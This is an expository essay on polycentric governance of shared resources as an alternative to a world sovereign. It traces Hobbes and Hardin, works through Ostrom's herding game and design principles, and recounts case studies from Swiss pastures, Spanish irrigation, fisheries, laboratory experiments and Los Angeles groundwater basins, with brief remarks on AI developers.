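# Polycentric governance of commons as an alternative to a world sovereign

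## The problem of shared resources and the case for a sovereign

In polycentric governance, many independent decision-making centres deal with a common problem and adjust to each other within a shared system of rules. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, 1961) used the idea to describe the many local governments around American cities. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, extended it to fisheries, irrigation systems and eventually the climate.

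Polycentric governance competes with an older idea, that people who share something valuable will ruin it, or each other, unless an authority has the power to punish them. Applied to the whole planet, the older idea becomes an argument for a world authority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis has revived that argument for dangerous technologies, which may include artificial intelligence. Under polycentric governance, states, firms and AI laboratories would restrain one another without a world authority.

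### From Hobbes to Hardin

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes starts from the premise that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in league with others. Competition for gain and the pursuit of reputation both lead to fighting, but his argument rests mainly on distrust. Even someone who would happily live within modest bounds has reason to strike first, because waiting leaves him exposed to attack, so conflict can arise without anyone being wicked. For Hobbes, a state of war lasts as long as people are known to be willing to fight and nothing assures them of peace, even if no one is fighting at the moment.

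Hobbes argues that mutual promises of restraint fail because whoever keeps his side first has no assurance that the other will follow, and any reasonable suspicion voids the agreement. As he puts it, "Covenants, without the sword, are but words." His solution is for everyone to hand their power to one man or one assembly, the sovereign, whom he names Leviathan. The sovereign makes people more afraid to break a promise than to keep it. Because the sovereign also makes the law, the law does not bind the sovereign.

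Hobbes noticed that sovereigns themselves remain in a state of nature with one another. He compared kings to gladiators, armed against each other with forts, guns and spies. But he did not call for a sovereign above them, because he thought their armed standoff protected their subjects' industry and so did not cause the misery that lawless individuals suffer. That reasoning depends on how much damage rival states can do, and in 1651 they could not end civilization. Anyone who argues for a world sovereign today goes further than Hobbes did, on the ground that his reason for stopping at the state no longer holds.

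The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the argument its modern form in a 1968 article in *Science*, and Elinor Ostrom opened her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) by criticizing it. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, while the damage from overgrazing comes later and falls on everyone. So each herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin used the pasture to illustrate overpopulation. Ten years later he wrote that the remedy was to make people answer to "a coercive force outside their individual psyches", which he called a "Leviathan", after Hobbes.

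The political scientist William Ophuls had already reached this conclusion in 1973. His essay *Leviathan or Oblivion?* argued that cooperation could not solve environmental problems, and that humanity would escape the tragedy of the commons, if at all, only "by recourse to the tragic necessity of Leviathan". Hardin allowed one other solution, private property, which a school of economists preferred. But owners can hardly fence ocean fish or the atmosphere as they can a meadow, so for global dangers the argument leaves a sovereign as the main option.

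### A herding game with numbers

Ostrom restated Hardin's story as a game for two herders. Their meadow can feed only a limited number of animals well for one season. Each herder either keeps to half that number or grazes as many as he can sell. Each earns 10 units of profit if both keep to their half, and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1.

If a herder's neighbour keeps to the limit, the herder gets 11 by overgrazing and 10 by keeping to the limit too. If the neighbour overgrazes, the herder gets 0 by overgrazing and −1 by keeping to the limit. Overgrazing is better for him in both cases, and the neighbour reasons the same way, so both overgraze and get 0 when each could have had 10. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

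The prediction of zero cooperation depends on conditions that are easy to forget once the story is familiar. Elinor Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, listed them:

- Everyone knows the full structure of the game and its payoffs, and nobody can change them.
- The players choose independently and at the same time.
- They do not communicate.
- No authority enforces agreements among them.
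- They play once, or a fixed number of times.

The last condition matters more than it seems to. Suppose two herders know they will share the meadow for exactly ten seasons. In the tenth, neither has future cooperation to lose, so both overgraze. Since restraint in the ninth season can't change that, both overgraze in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. Now suppose there is some chance of another season after each one, and each herder keeps to the limit until the other breaks it, then overgrazes for good. Breaking the limit gains a herder 1 unit now but loses 10 in every later season. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the chance of another season exceeds one in eleven. Both may still overgraze if each expects the other to, but a sufficient chance of future seasons lets them do better without a sovereign.

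Elinor Ostrom accepted the model but thought people misused it by treating its fixed conditions as facts about the world. The prisoners in the original story cannot change the district attorney's terms because they are in jail, but herders can talk, post a guard or rewrite the rules.

She also modeled the sovereign as a central agency that fines overgrazers 2 units each. If the agency never errs, the dilemma disappears. If it judges correctly only 70% of the time, it lets some offenders off and fines some innocent herders, and the average payoffs change again.

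| | Both keep the limit | One keeps it, the other overgrazes | Both overgraze |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | 10 and 10 | −1 and 11 | 0 and 0 |
| Fine of 2, always correct | 10 and 10 | −1 and 9 | −2 and −2 |
| Fine of 2, correct 70% of the time | 9.4 and 9.4 | −1.6 and 9.6 | −1.4 and −1.4 |

In the bottom row, overgrazing is again the better choice whatever the neighbour does, and both herders end up worse off than they would with no agency. With this fine, the agency must be right more than 75% of the time to do any good. A harsher fine lowers the accuracy required. With a fine of 10, anything above 55% is enough, but at 55% obedient herders each lose an average of 4.5 units to mistaken fines. These figures exclude the cost of running the agency.

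In Elinor Ostrom's own alternative, the herders write a contract and pay someone to enforce it. They must all agree to it, and each will sign if his share of the enforcement cost is below the 10 units he stands to gain. They know the meadow, see each other's animals, and have a strong incentive to report anyone who cheats. Ostrom pointed out that businesses already hire private arbitrators and sports leagues hire their own monitors.

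This contract is a real alternative to Leviathan, though a less radical one than it first appears. The parties choose the terms and can refuse them, but they still need an outsider to enforce the contract without fail. Unanimous agreement is also easier to reach in a small group. When only two herders share a meadow, one who refuses to sign also loses the benefits of the deal himself. In a large group, he may be able to stay out and still benefit from everyone else's restraint.

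### Types of goods, and how efforts combine

It is hard to keep anyone from using a fishery or a weather forecast. A fish that one boat lands is gone for the others, while a forecast stays just as useful however many people read it. Economists call the fishery a common-pool resource and the forecast a public good. The danger is that people will take too much from a common-pool resource and contribute too little to a public good. Dietz and Ostrom (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, illustrate the second problem with public radio, which people can hear whether or not they donate and which no single donation noticeably improves.

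A single problem can involve both a common-pool resource and a public good. In climate change, the resource is the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, and the public good is a stable climate. Protection from a global catastrophe is among the purest public goods because nobody can be excluded from it.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that rational, self-interested people will not supply such goods unless the group is quite small or they are forced or specially rewarded to do so. He left open whether middle-sized groups would supply them, and Ostrom points out that he defined such groups by how noticeable each member's actions are. By that test, a handful of companies building the most capable AI models looks far more manageable than a billion drivers.

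The way separate efforts combine also matters. Another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, set out three cases in 1983. In the first, the result is the sum of the efforts. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that somebody avoids emitting helps by about the same amount, so a willing group achieves something even if others don't join.

In the second, the weakest effort determines the outcome. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the stretch of sea wall in front of his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the extra height of the neighbours' walls is wasted. Disease eradication works similarly, since one country where the infection persists can undo the work of all the others.

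In the third case, the outcome depends on the single best effort. If one country can deflect an incoming asteroid, the planet is safe even if the others do nothing. The difficulty is getting someone to pay, and perhaps stopping several countries from trying at once.

These differences affect whether having many authorities is an advantage. Suppose five independent authorities each make a serious mistake one time in ten. If they look after five separate fisheries, the chance that all five fail together is one in 100,000, and if one fails, the other four can learn from it. If they guard five stretches of an island's sea wall, the chance that at least one fails and the island floods is 41%. A polycentric arrangement for AI would resemble the fisheries for some harms and the sea wall for others, such as those from a model that could cause a catastrophe if any one developer released it.

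### Many centres within one system of rules

By the late 1950s, reformers saw the overlapping counties, cities and special districts of a typical American metropolitan area as "organized chaos" and wanted to merge them into a single government. Ostrom and colleagues borrowed a nickname for that government, Gargantua, and argued against assuming that it would work better. Different public services may suit organizations of different sizes, so one boundary may not be right for all of them.

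They used "polycentric" to mean that an area had many formally independent centres of decision-making. Whether those centres behaved as a system was an empirical question. For that reason, the political scientist Michael McGinnis proposes leaving good order out of the formal definition, because a place can have many centres and still be disorderly. Ten towns along a river that each discharge sewage onto the next are merely fragmented. They begin to form a system when they take account of one another, for example by bargaining over treatment works or taking disputes to a court whose rulings they accept.

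Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, acknowledged that the 1961 article had said too little about the court. He took his later definition of a polycentric order from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In such an order, many elements act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Those rules distinguish it from anarchy, but someone has to enforce them, and Ostrom wrote that any lasting social order depends on some people's ability to apply sanctions to others. In a monocentric system one office holds the final monopoly of legitimate force, whereas in a polycentric system many offices hold limited powers to make, enforce and change the law, and none has that monopoly.

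*Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) includes the same restriction in its definition, which gives each centre "limited and autonomous prerogatives". Without that limit, each centre would be a sovereign, and a world with many centres would still be Hobbes's world of gladiators.

Polanyi thought that science, markets and courts could organize themselves in this way, but he implied that government still needed an ultimate authority. Vincent Ostrom disagreed. Hobbes had held that whoever makes the law must stand above it. The American constitution, as Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended it, instead divides power so that each branch can block the others and citizens can challenge officials in court. Vincent Ostrom also had a practical objection to a single command. People at the top have limited knowledge, more reaches them than they can handle, and subordinates shade their reports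 to please them, which is one way an agency ends up being right only 70% of the time.

His answer to Hobbes is a good one for a country, but it is less clear that it works between countries. The American branches check each other under one constitution, with courts that officials usually obey. The 1961 article mentions in a footnote that the concept applies equally to the regional administration of international affairs, but countries share no comparable set of enforceable rules, and the most powerful can often ignore a ruling they dislike.

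Science, Polanyi's favourite example, offers some encouragement, because scientists around the world coordinate without a chief by sharing a standard of what counts as a good result. But according to Aligica and Tarko, Polanyi credited the success of science to trial and error. A laboratory whose experiment fails loses some time and money, and the others learn from the failure. This leaves two questions about polycentric governance as a substitute for a world sovereign. The first is whether states and companies can sustain a general system of rules with no state above them. The second is whether a method that improves by correcting its mistakes can handle a harm that allows no second attempt.

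## Village pastures, irrigation and fisheries: where the eight design principles came from

Most of the evidence in *Governing the Commons* came from other people's fieldwork. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University listed almost 5,000 studies of shared resources by anthropologists, historians, engineers and others who seldom cited one another. They picked out the far fewer studies that described the resource, its users, their rules and the results in enough detail to compare. For the book, Ostrom chose only resources that lay within a single country and had between 50 and 15,000 users who depended on them for much of their income. Some of these groups had looked after a pasture or a canal for centuries without a sovereign supervising them, while others had failed within a generation.

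### Törbel: no more cows than you can feed in winter

Törbel is a Swiss village of about 600 people on a steep, dry mountainside in the canton of Valais. Families there own their grain plots, gardens and hay meadows, while the high summer pasture, called the alp, belongs to the village. The anthropologist Robert Netting found that the villagers had known the advantages of both private and communal ownership for at least five centuries and used each where it worked better. A garden produces enough to justify one family's work, but the alp yields little per hectare and is useful only in large stretches, so splitting it into private strips would have made it less useful.

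In 1483 the residents of Törbel signed articles founding an association to regulate the alp, the forests and the waste land. An outsider who bought land in the village got no right to the commons, and the existing members decided whom to admit. The main rule for the pasture, recorded in a regulation of 1517, was that nobody could send more cows to the alp than he could feed through the winter. Winter feed came from a family's own hay, so its private meadows limited how many cows it could graze on the shared pasture. The rule favoured families with more land, but it meant the village didn't have to argue every year about how many cows each household could send.

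A local official imposed substantial fines on anyone who went over the quota, and he kept half of each fine. Catching offenders took almost no work. Village herdsmen tended all the cows together and made cheese from the milk, and each family's share depended on how many cows it had sent. Someone therefore had to count the cows on arrival anyway, and a family that kept a cow out of the count would have lost the cheese from it.

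The village had similarly simple rules for timber. The forester marked the trees that were ready, teams of households felled them and piled the logs into roughly equal stacks, and the households then drew lots for them. Nobody gained by building one stack larger than the rest, and anyone cutting wood at another time of year was obviously breaking the rules.

Törbel's land has stayed productive for centuries, partly because late marriage, celibacy and emigration held down the number of people living off it until the nineteenth century.

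### Valencia: the next man in line

Around Valencia, in eastern Spain, farmers share the water of the Turia River. Rainfall is low, the river's flow varies greatly from year to year, and more than four-fifths of the farms are smaller than a hectare, so a missed watering can ruin a family's crop. Eighty-four irrigators from two of the canals met in a monastery on 29 May 1435 to approve written rules on who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, and what fines to charge. Many of the rules were already old. Ostrom estimated that farmers there had been meeting to set their own rules for at least 550 years, and probably for close to 1,000.

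The right to water goes with the land. In ordinary years, when water is short but not severely so, the branches of each canal take turns, and the farmers along each branch take turns from the head to the tail. When the water reaches a farmer's gate, he may use as much as he needs, as long as he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the canal's officials decide how long each farmer may irrigate and give priority to the crops in most need.

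A farmer whose turn is coming works near the canal so as not to miss it, and from there he can easily watch the man ahead of him. He wants that man to finish on time, and the man ahead makes sure that he doesn't start early. Paid guards, called ditch-riders, also patrol. They answer to the syndic, the canal's elected head, who must farm land on the canal himself and can lose his post if he shares out the water unfairly. Disputes go to a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral, without lawyers and in front of a crowd. The syndics of the canals sit as judges, but the syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

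The best evidence on cheating comes from Castellón, which had a very similar system and whose books of fines survive for two medieval years. Accusations by guards and farmers led to 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, of which about 200 a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom assumed that each of roughly 1,000 households had one chance to steal in every two-week rotation. That gives some 25,000 opportunities a year and a recorded theft rate of 0.8%. If the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate would have been about 3%. The number of opportunities is a guess, since a farmer beside a full canal might be tempted more than once a fortnight, but more opportunities would make the rate even lower.

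The officials could have charged high fines, but according to the historian Thomas Glick they charged "a few pennies at the most", and adjusted the sum to the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book again.

### Alanya: a rota that polices itself

About 100 fishers worked the inshore waters of Alanya, in Turkey, many in boats with a crew of two or three. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently, and wasting time and money racing to reach them. The local cooperative, to which half of them belonged, spent more than a decade trying ways to share the fishing sites.

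Under the system they settled on, every licensed fisher goes on a list each September, whether or not he belongs to the cooperative. A second list names the fishing sites, which are spaced so that a net at one does not block fish from reaching the next. The fishers draw lots for their starting places. Until January each boat moves one site east every day, and from January to May it moves west. The fish migrate along the coast and back over the same months, so the rota gives every boat an equal chance at them.

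There are no patrols or fixed fines. A fisher arrives early on the day he has the right to a good site, so anyone who sneaks over from a poor site will run into the person with the strongest reason to object. The cheat wastes his morning and risks a fight in which everyone else would side against him, because they all want the same protection on their own good days. Breaches were few, and the fishers settled them in the local coffeehouse.

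Ostrom doubted that government officials could have designed the rota, since mapping the sites took years of fishing them. But she classed Alanya as fragile. The rota divided the sites among licence holders but did not limit how many people held a licence, and the fishers had no regular meeting at which to change the rules if newcomers arrived.

### Mawelle: good rules and too many nets

Newcomers did arrive at Mawelle, a village on the southern coast of Sri Lanka. About 300 fishers lived there, and many of them caught anchovies with beach seines, half-mile-long nets hauled in by at least eight men. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, so the owners launched them in a fixed order that gave each net a turn at the best place at dawn. The anthropologist Paul Alexander spent two years in the village and never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, although there were three murders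 and seventeen serious assaults during that time.

The trouble was that families could gain by adding nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets, a man with one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If two sons inherited that share jointly, each would get 1/320. If one of them instead gained a share by helping to build a twenty-first net, each would get 1/168, almost twice as much. Once the beach was in constant use, an extra net caught hardly any extra fish, so the sons' gain came out of other families' shares of the catch.

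A 1933 law limited the number of nets to the 32 already in use, but officials did not enforce it, and by 1945 there were 71. The villagers petitioned repeatedly for a limit, and in 1946 an official agreed to one of 77, which slowed the growth for nearly twenty years. Then an entrepreneur won the support of the local member of parliament and registered more nets. The other owners tried to keep the new nets out. One family owned shares in net 1 and net 84, so when net 84's turn came, it launched net 1 instead, restarting the cycle before any of the new nets could go out. In 1966 this led to a brawl at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. By 1971 Mawelle had about 100 nets, when 20 to 30 would have been best, and the average net went into the water seven times that year.

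The villagers understood what was happening to them, but unlike Törbel's citizens, they had no authority to close the list. The officials who had that authority found it more useful to grant favours.

### The eight principles

Ostrom wanted to know what the long-lived systems had in common. She and her colleagues first looked for particular rules that went with success but found none. They counted 27 ways of deciding who could use a resource and 112 rules about when, where and how much to harvest. A rule that worked in one place failed in another. So she described more general features that the lasting institutions shared and the failed ones mostly lacked. She called them design principles, although the villagers had never had such a list in mind.

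1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group entitled to use it. Without them, a fisher who leaves fish in the sea may only be saving them for a stranger.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more. In the Spanish irrigation systems, the farmers who receive the most water pay the highest fees, so the others have less reason to feel exploited and stop paying.
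3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. They know the resource at first hand, and they can replace a rule that turned out to be too expensive to enforce.
4. Monitors keep an eye on the users and on the condition of the resource, and they are either users themselves or answerable to them. A guard whom the farmers can dismiss has a reason to do the job properly.
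5. Penalties start low and rise with the seriousness of the offence or with repetition. Someone who slips once can return to good standing, and someone who cheats persistently can't go on treating a small fine as the price of cheating.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Even a rule that each household must send one person to clean the canal for a day leaves room for argument. Does a nine-year-old count? If one family sends a child and nobody objects, other families will do the same, and the canal will stay dirty.
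7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules. Otherwise the loser of a local decision can ask officials to overturn it, as happened at Mawelle.
8. In larger systems, small organizations work inside bigger ones. Valencia's farmers run their own canals, and the heads of seven canals meet to decide when to apply the rules for low water. A fair rota on one canal would be useless if the canals upstream emptied the river.

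Ostrom called this list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary. The principles also depend on each other. In Mawelle, for example, rules suited to local conditions and careful monitoring kept the queue in order, but the fishery still became steadily less profitable.

### Why small fines can be enough

Enforcement is itself a public good. Someone who catches a water thief protects everyone's supply but bears the trouble alone, so each farmer would rather leave it to the others. The philosopher Jon Elster gave this as a reason to doubt that people would punish each other at all. Yet the users in Ostrom's lasting cases did their own monitoring and punishing, and her explanation for this is probably the most original part of the book.

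Some monitors were paid. In Japanese mountain villages that the political scientist Margaret McKean studied, young men patrolled the common forest on horseback and could demand cash and sake from trespassers for their own enjoyment. A less obvious benefit of monitoring is learning whether others follow the rules. Most people in these systems are willing to comply as long as most of the others do, but none of them wants to be the only one. A farmer who walks the canal and finds nobody stealing water learns that he can safely go on obeying the rules, though earlier theorists assumed he had wasted his time.

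Ostrom described the villagers' rule-following as quasi-voluntary compliance, a term she borrowed from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had studied taxpayers. Most people who pay tax choose to do so, but the state can punish those who don't, which reassures the rest that they aren't fools for paying. In Levi's account a ruler usually does the punishing, but in the villages the users did it themselves.

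In the repeated herding game, the threat of permanent retaliation could keep both herders to the limit. Among real people, it would work badly. Castellón recorded 200 thefts a year, or eight in each of about 25 rotations. If the irrigators had carried out such a threat, the system would have collapsed in its first two weeks. Ostrom and her colleagues did not find one group that used this strategy in all the cases they later coded.

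Groups that last tolerate some cheating, so they keep fines for a first offense small. A farmer who steals water once to save a dying crop is still likely to obey the rules next month. Catching him stops the theft, shows everyone that the guards are watching, and damages his reputation a little. A heavy fine would also make him resentful. Penalties rise for repeat offenders because they give others reason to doubt that obeying is worthwhile. In the Japanese villages, the penalties could go as far as banishment.

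This tolerance could extend to widespread rule-breaking. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the village of Yamanoka was cutting wood illegally at night, and almost everyone knew it. According to McKean, the inspectors kept quiet because they thought the hardship was temporary and the forest could withstand the cutting. The villagers took no more than they desperately needed, and the forest survived.

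In another village, Shiwa, a severe drought tempted people, even the guards, to break the dikes and take the water. One breach could do great harm to others, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching each other, until the emergency was over. Small fines and second chances work when the community can absorb a violation. When it can't, compliance has to be close to perfect. Shiwa achieved that only for a short time, on dikes that its own men could patrol. A danger that could cause a catastrophe in any year would require the same vigilance permanently.

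### Covenants and swords in the laboratory

Villages differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much talking and punishment each contribute to cooperation. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) separated the two effects in an experiment. The paper's title is a reply to Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are but words.

In each round, eight students at computers divided tokens between two investments. One paid a fixed return per token. The other behaved like a fishery, with a total return that rose at first and then fell as the group put in more tokens. Each player's share of that return was proportional to the tokens he had put in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the fishery, and at 72 the fishery paid no more than the fixed return. If X is the group's total in the fishery and x is one player's contribution, that player's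 profit above the fixed return is proportional to x(72 − X).

Under that formula, if eight players put in an average of 4.5 tokens each, they earn an average of 4.5 × 36 = 162 units each. If one of them puts in 20 tokens and the others don't change their amounts, he earns 20 × 20.5 = 410 units and the others' average falls to 92. When everyone reasons this way, they end up putting in eight tokens each. At that point nobody can gain by changing alone, and the group makes only 40% of the profit it could have made.

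The experimenters then varied what the players could do. Some groups could not communicate. Others could talk face to face, either once or before every round, but their promises were not binding. In another version, players could not talk but could pay a fee to fine each other. Finally, some groups talked once and decided for themselves whether to have fines.

| | Share of the maximum profit | Share after fees and fines |
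|---|---|---|
| No communication | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, and fines the group chose | 93% | 90% |

Without communication, the players did even worse than the theory of pure self-interest predicts. Talking helped a great deal, even though players could not fine anyone who broke an agreement. They saw only the group's total after each round, so when it was too high they scolded the unknown cheat and renewed the agreement. When players could fine each other but not talk, they paid to punish much more often than the theory predicts, sometimes in revenge for a fine they had received, and the punishment cost more than the group gained from restraint.

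Fines may not explain the whole gap between the 90% in the last row and the 56% made by groups that talked once and turned down fines. The groups that adopted fines had selected themselves and may have been more cooperative from the start. The computer also collected every fine. Ostrom and colleagues showed that a group can use fines well when it has agreed what they are for and their collection is guaranteed from outside the group.

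People who live off a commons behave in much the same way. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) ran a similar game with villagers in rural Colombia, who decided how long to spend gathering from an imaginary forest. Players in five villages could talk to each other, while in five others the experimenters imposed the ideal limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for anyone over it. The villagers under the imposed limit took more from the forest than those who could talk. That inspection rate is realistic for a poor rural area, though a state able to inspect everybody would presumably have done better.

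### How well the principles have held up

Ostrom derived the principles from communities that had lasted, so finding all of them in Törbel and Valencia does not test whether they work. She therefore compared these communities with cases that had failed. None of the clear failures met more than three of the principles, and the Turkish fishery at Bodrum met none. This suggests that the principles matter, but she had only a handful of failures, and she already knew how each case had turned out when she scored it. Commons that collapsed centuries ago have also left far fewer documents than those that survived.

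In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás examined a larger sample, reviewing about a hundred studies of the principles in other places. Around two-thirds supported the general pattern that most of the principles were present where a resource was in good shape and missing where it was not. Several of the dissenting researchers had read the principles as a strict blueprint and objected that successful groups were more flexible.

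The reviewers also split three of the principles in two, because each combined two conditions and a group can meet one without the other. A group may know exactly who its members are, even though the fish they catch swim across any boundary it sets. Its rules may suit the local ecology but divide the costs unfairly. It may watch its members closely without noticing that the forest is thinning. Ostrom accepted all three changes.

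The importance of some principles depends on the resource. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems in *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* (2016). Clear membership mattered more for mobile resources such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for stationary ones such as trees. Across all of these systems, it was important that rules suited local conditions and that people's benefits fairly matched their contributions.

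Comparisons with government management are harder to dismiss as a selection of cases that happened to survive. Wai Fung Lam's *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1998) found that farmer-run systems were in better repair than government-run ones, produced more food and brought more water to the fields at the far end of the canal, after allowing for differences in terrain. Later work covering 229 systems confirmed the advantage. *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005), by Clark Gibson, John Williams and Elinor Ostrom, studied 178 groups of forest users and found denser forest where users monitored more regularly, whether or not they had a formal organization. Cause and effect could run both ways, since people have more reason to monitor a forest that is still in good condition.

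A more serious objection for larger problems is that the groups in the book were mostly small and their members alike. One case did have around 15,000 users, and Valencia's nested canals show how a large system can keep most decisions local. Valencia's medieval irrigators also had a reputation for fighting over water at the slightest provocation. But the members of each group wanted roughly the same thing from the resource, and the villagers of Törbel had taken care to keep outsiders away from theirs.

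Bodrum shows what can happen when users want different things. About 400 fishers worked there in 1983, on everything from small boats to trawlers, alongside spear-fishers, charter captains and amateurs who sold their surplus. The government had encouraged some fishers to build trawlers and then rarely enforced the rule that kept trawlers three miles from shore. Almost any restriction would have helped one group and harmed another. The cooperative tried to mediate through the 1970s, but by 1983 it no longer existed. Ostrom blamed the group's size and conflicting interests, and a political system that gave the fishers no easy way to reach an agreement they could enforce.

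Eduardo Araral (2014), in *Ostrom, Hardin and the Commons*, argues that Ostrom's criticism of Hardin holds for small, locally governed commons, but that Hardin remains right about large, open ones. Ostrom had already conceded much of this. She wrote that simple models like Hardin's work well for large resources whose users act independently, do not communicate and would find it hard to change the rules, citing the collapse of the Pacific sardine and the Antarctic blue whale as examples.

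Whaling is an awkward example for both of them. Only a few countries sent fleets to the Antarctic, and from 1949 they met regularly in the International Whaling Commission, which set a limit on the catch. But the limit was too high, any country could refuse to accept a stricter one, and the Soviet Union falsified its catch reports for years. Observers from other countries did not begin sailing with the fleets until 1972, when hardly any blue whales were left.

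## Groundwater and policing around American cities: many authorities under one legal order

The cities, companies and farmers who pumped groundwater from under Los Angeles were ruining a resource they shared, as the whaling countries were, but unlike those countries they could take each other to court. Elinor Ostrom followed their negotiations for her doctoral dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship* (Ostrom, 1965). She described the rule they started with as "take what you can get and keep what you can", according to Erik Nordman, who has written a book about her work.

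### The pumping race

Beds of sand and gravel under the Los Angeles plain hold water that seeps in from the hills. In 1985 it cost about $134 to pump an acre-foot (about 1,230 cubic metres) from the ground and $240 to buy one brought by aqueduct from northern California or the Colorado River. The basins were worth even more as storage for the hours and seasons of heavy demand. According to Ostrom, replacing the storage in West Basin alone would have cost about $3 billion.

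A basin's safe yield is the average amount of water that flows into it each year. If people pump more than that for long enough, the water level falls. Near the coast it can drop below sea level, and then seawater moves in through the gravel and owners have to abandon their wells, starting with those closest to the shore. Drained gravel can also pack down so that it never holds as much water again. The users risked losing the basins permanently, although the damage would take decades and they would have some warning when the first wells turned salty.

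Each user still gained by pumping more. Neighbours could take any water a user left in the ground, and everyone shared the extra cost of pumping as the water level fell. California law made this race to pump worse. Landowners above a basin had a right to use its water on their land. Cities and water companies that piped the water elsewhere could take only the surplus, with priority for the earliest users. But anyone who openly took non-surplus water for five years could gain a right that outranked the landowners'.

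Nobody knew the safe yield or how much the others were pumping, so nobody could tell whether there was a surplus. A landowner who sued too early would lose because the court would find there was enough water for everyone, but one who waited too long might already have lost his right. Lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend the pumping later.

### Raymond Basin: a lawsuit that led to a bargain

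The users of Raymond Basin, which covers 40 square miles around Pasadena, were the first to reach a settlement. Their basin was too far inland for seawater to reach, but they had been pumping more than its safe yield since 1913. Pasadena pumped about as much as all the others combined, so for a while it was willing to replenish the basin at its own expense. From 1914 to 1923 the city caught floodwater and spread it over gravel to sink in, even though its neighbours could then pump it out. In the 1930s it asked the other users to join it in pumping less. They refused, and in 1937 Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other users.

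The court asked state engineers to study the basin, which took until 1943 and cost about $53,000. They found that users were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year, while the safe yield was 21,900. Everyone now had the same figures. They also knew that if they failed to agree, a judge would decide who had to cut back, so they could not go back to the pumping race.

The judge's decision was hard to predict. Ostrom illustrates the problem with a hypothetical in round numbers, where the landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet, the cities and companies pump 18,000, and the total has to fall from 30,000 to 22,000. If the judge fully protects the cities and companies, the landowners keep only 4,000. If he fully protects the landowners, the cities and companies keep only 10,000. Cutting everyone by the same percentage leaves the landowners with 8,800 and the cities and companies with 13,200. Both sides give up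 the chance of complete victory, but they avoid their worst result and the cost of a long trial.

The users chose the equal cut. Their lawyers justified it by arguing that each user had openly taken water that the basin could not spare, so each had gained rights against all the others. Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed the agreement. It helped that a single lawyer, Kenneth Wright, represented 16 of them. One of the two holdouts signed later, but the California-Michigan Land and Water Company never did. In December 1944 the judge made the agreement binding on everyone, including that company, and the California Supreme Court upheld his decision.

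### West Basin: agreement among hundreds of users

West Basin lies along the coast and covers 170 square miles. Its lawsuit involved about 500 parties, although 19 of them pumped roughly 85% of the water. Wells near the shore began to turn salty in the early 1940s. Users farther inland thought this was a local problem until a 1944 study found no natural barrier that would stop seawater from spreading through the whole basin.

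The main users formed the West Basin Water Association, which gave its members the same technical information. In October 1945, three users went to court. The state's engineers needed years to work out how much water so many users had been pumping. Their findings alarmed even the lawsuit's supporters. The safe yield was 30,000 acre-feet a year, and by 1952 users were taking 90,000, so they would have to cut their pumping by two-thirds.

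A committee of six lawyers and five engineers from the association looked for a smaller cut that its members would accept. The engineers thought users could cut pumping by 25% to 30% without serious economic harm, and the committee set each user's share according to what it had pumped in 1949. Nobody wanted to cut back while competitors kept pumping, so the agreement would take effect only if users with 80% of the shares signed it and the court approved.

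Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, call this a contingent contract. It protected a user who signed from being the only one to cut back. Once it was in force, any party could sue another that broke it. Unlike the herders in the repeated game, the water users could punish one offender without ending the agreement.

By November 1954, users with 82.5% of the shares had signed, and water levels soon began to rise. Two large users stayed out. The California Water Service Company thought the 1949 figures rewarded firms that had recently increased their pumping, but it kept to its share. The city of Hawthorne, which was inland and believed its wells were safe, pumped more than its share. Its officials argued that a city's needs should come before industry's. By 1960 Hawthorne was exceeding its share by more than 2,250 acre-feet a year,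 and the falling water level under the city was harming users nearby. The association sent envoys and gave Hawthorne's mayor a seat on its executive committee, but the city still would not sign.

In August 1961 the court approved a final agreement that limited pumping to a total of 64,065 acre-feet a year, and made it binding on everyone. A Hawthorne councilman congratulated the other users on their victory and promised to fight the agreement "through every court in the land". The city lost its appeal and reduced its pumping.

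Neighbouring Central Basin was larger still, but its users had seen what happened in West Basin. They hired engineers to study their basin before going to court, and they left the smallest well owners out of the case. They had an interim agreement within ten months of suing, and reaching a settlement cost them less than a sixth of what West Basin's users had spent.

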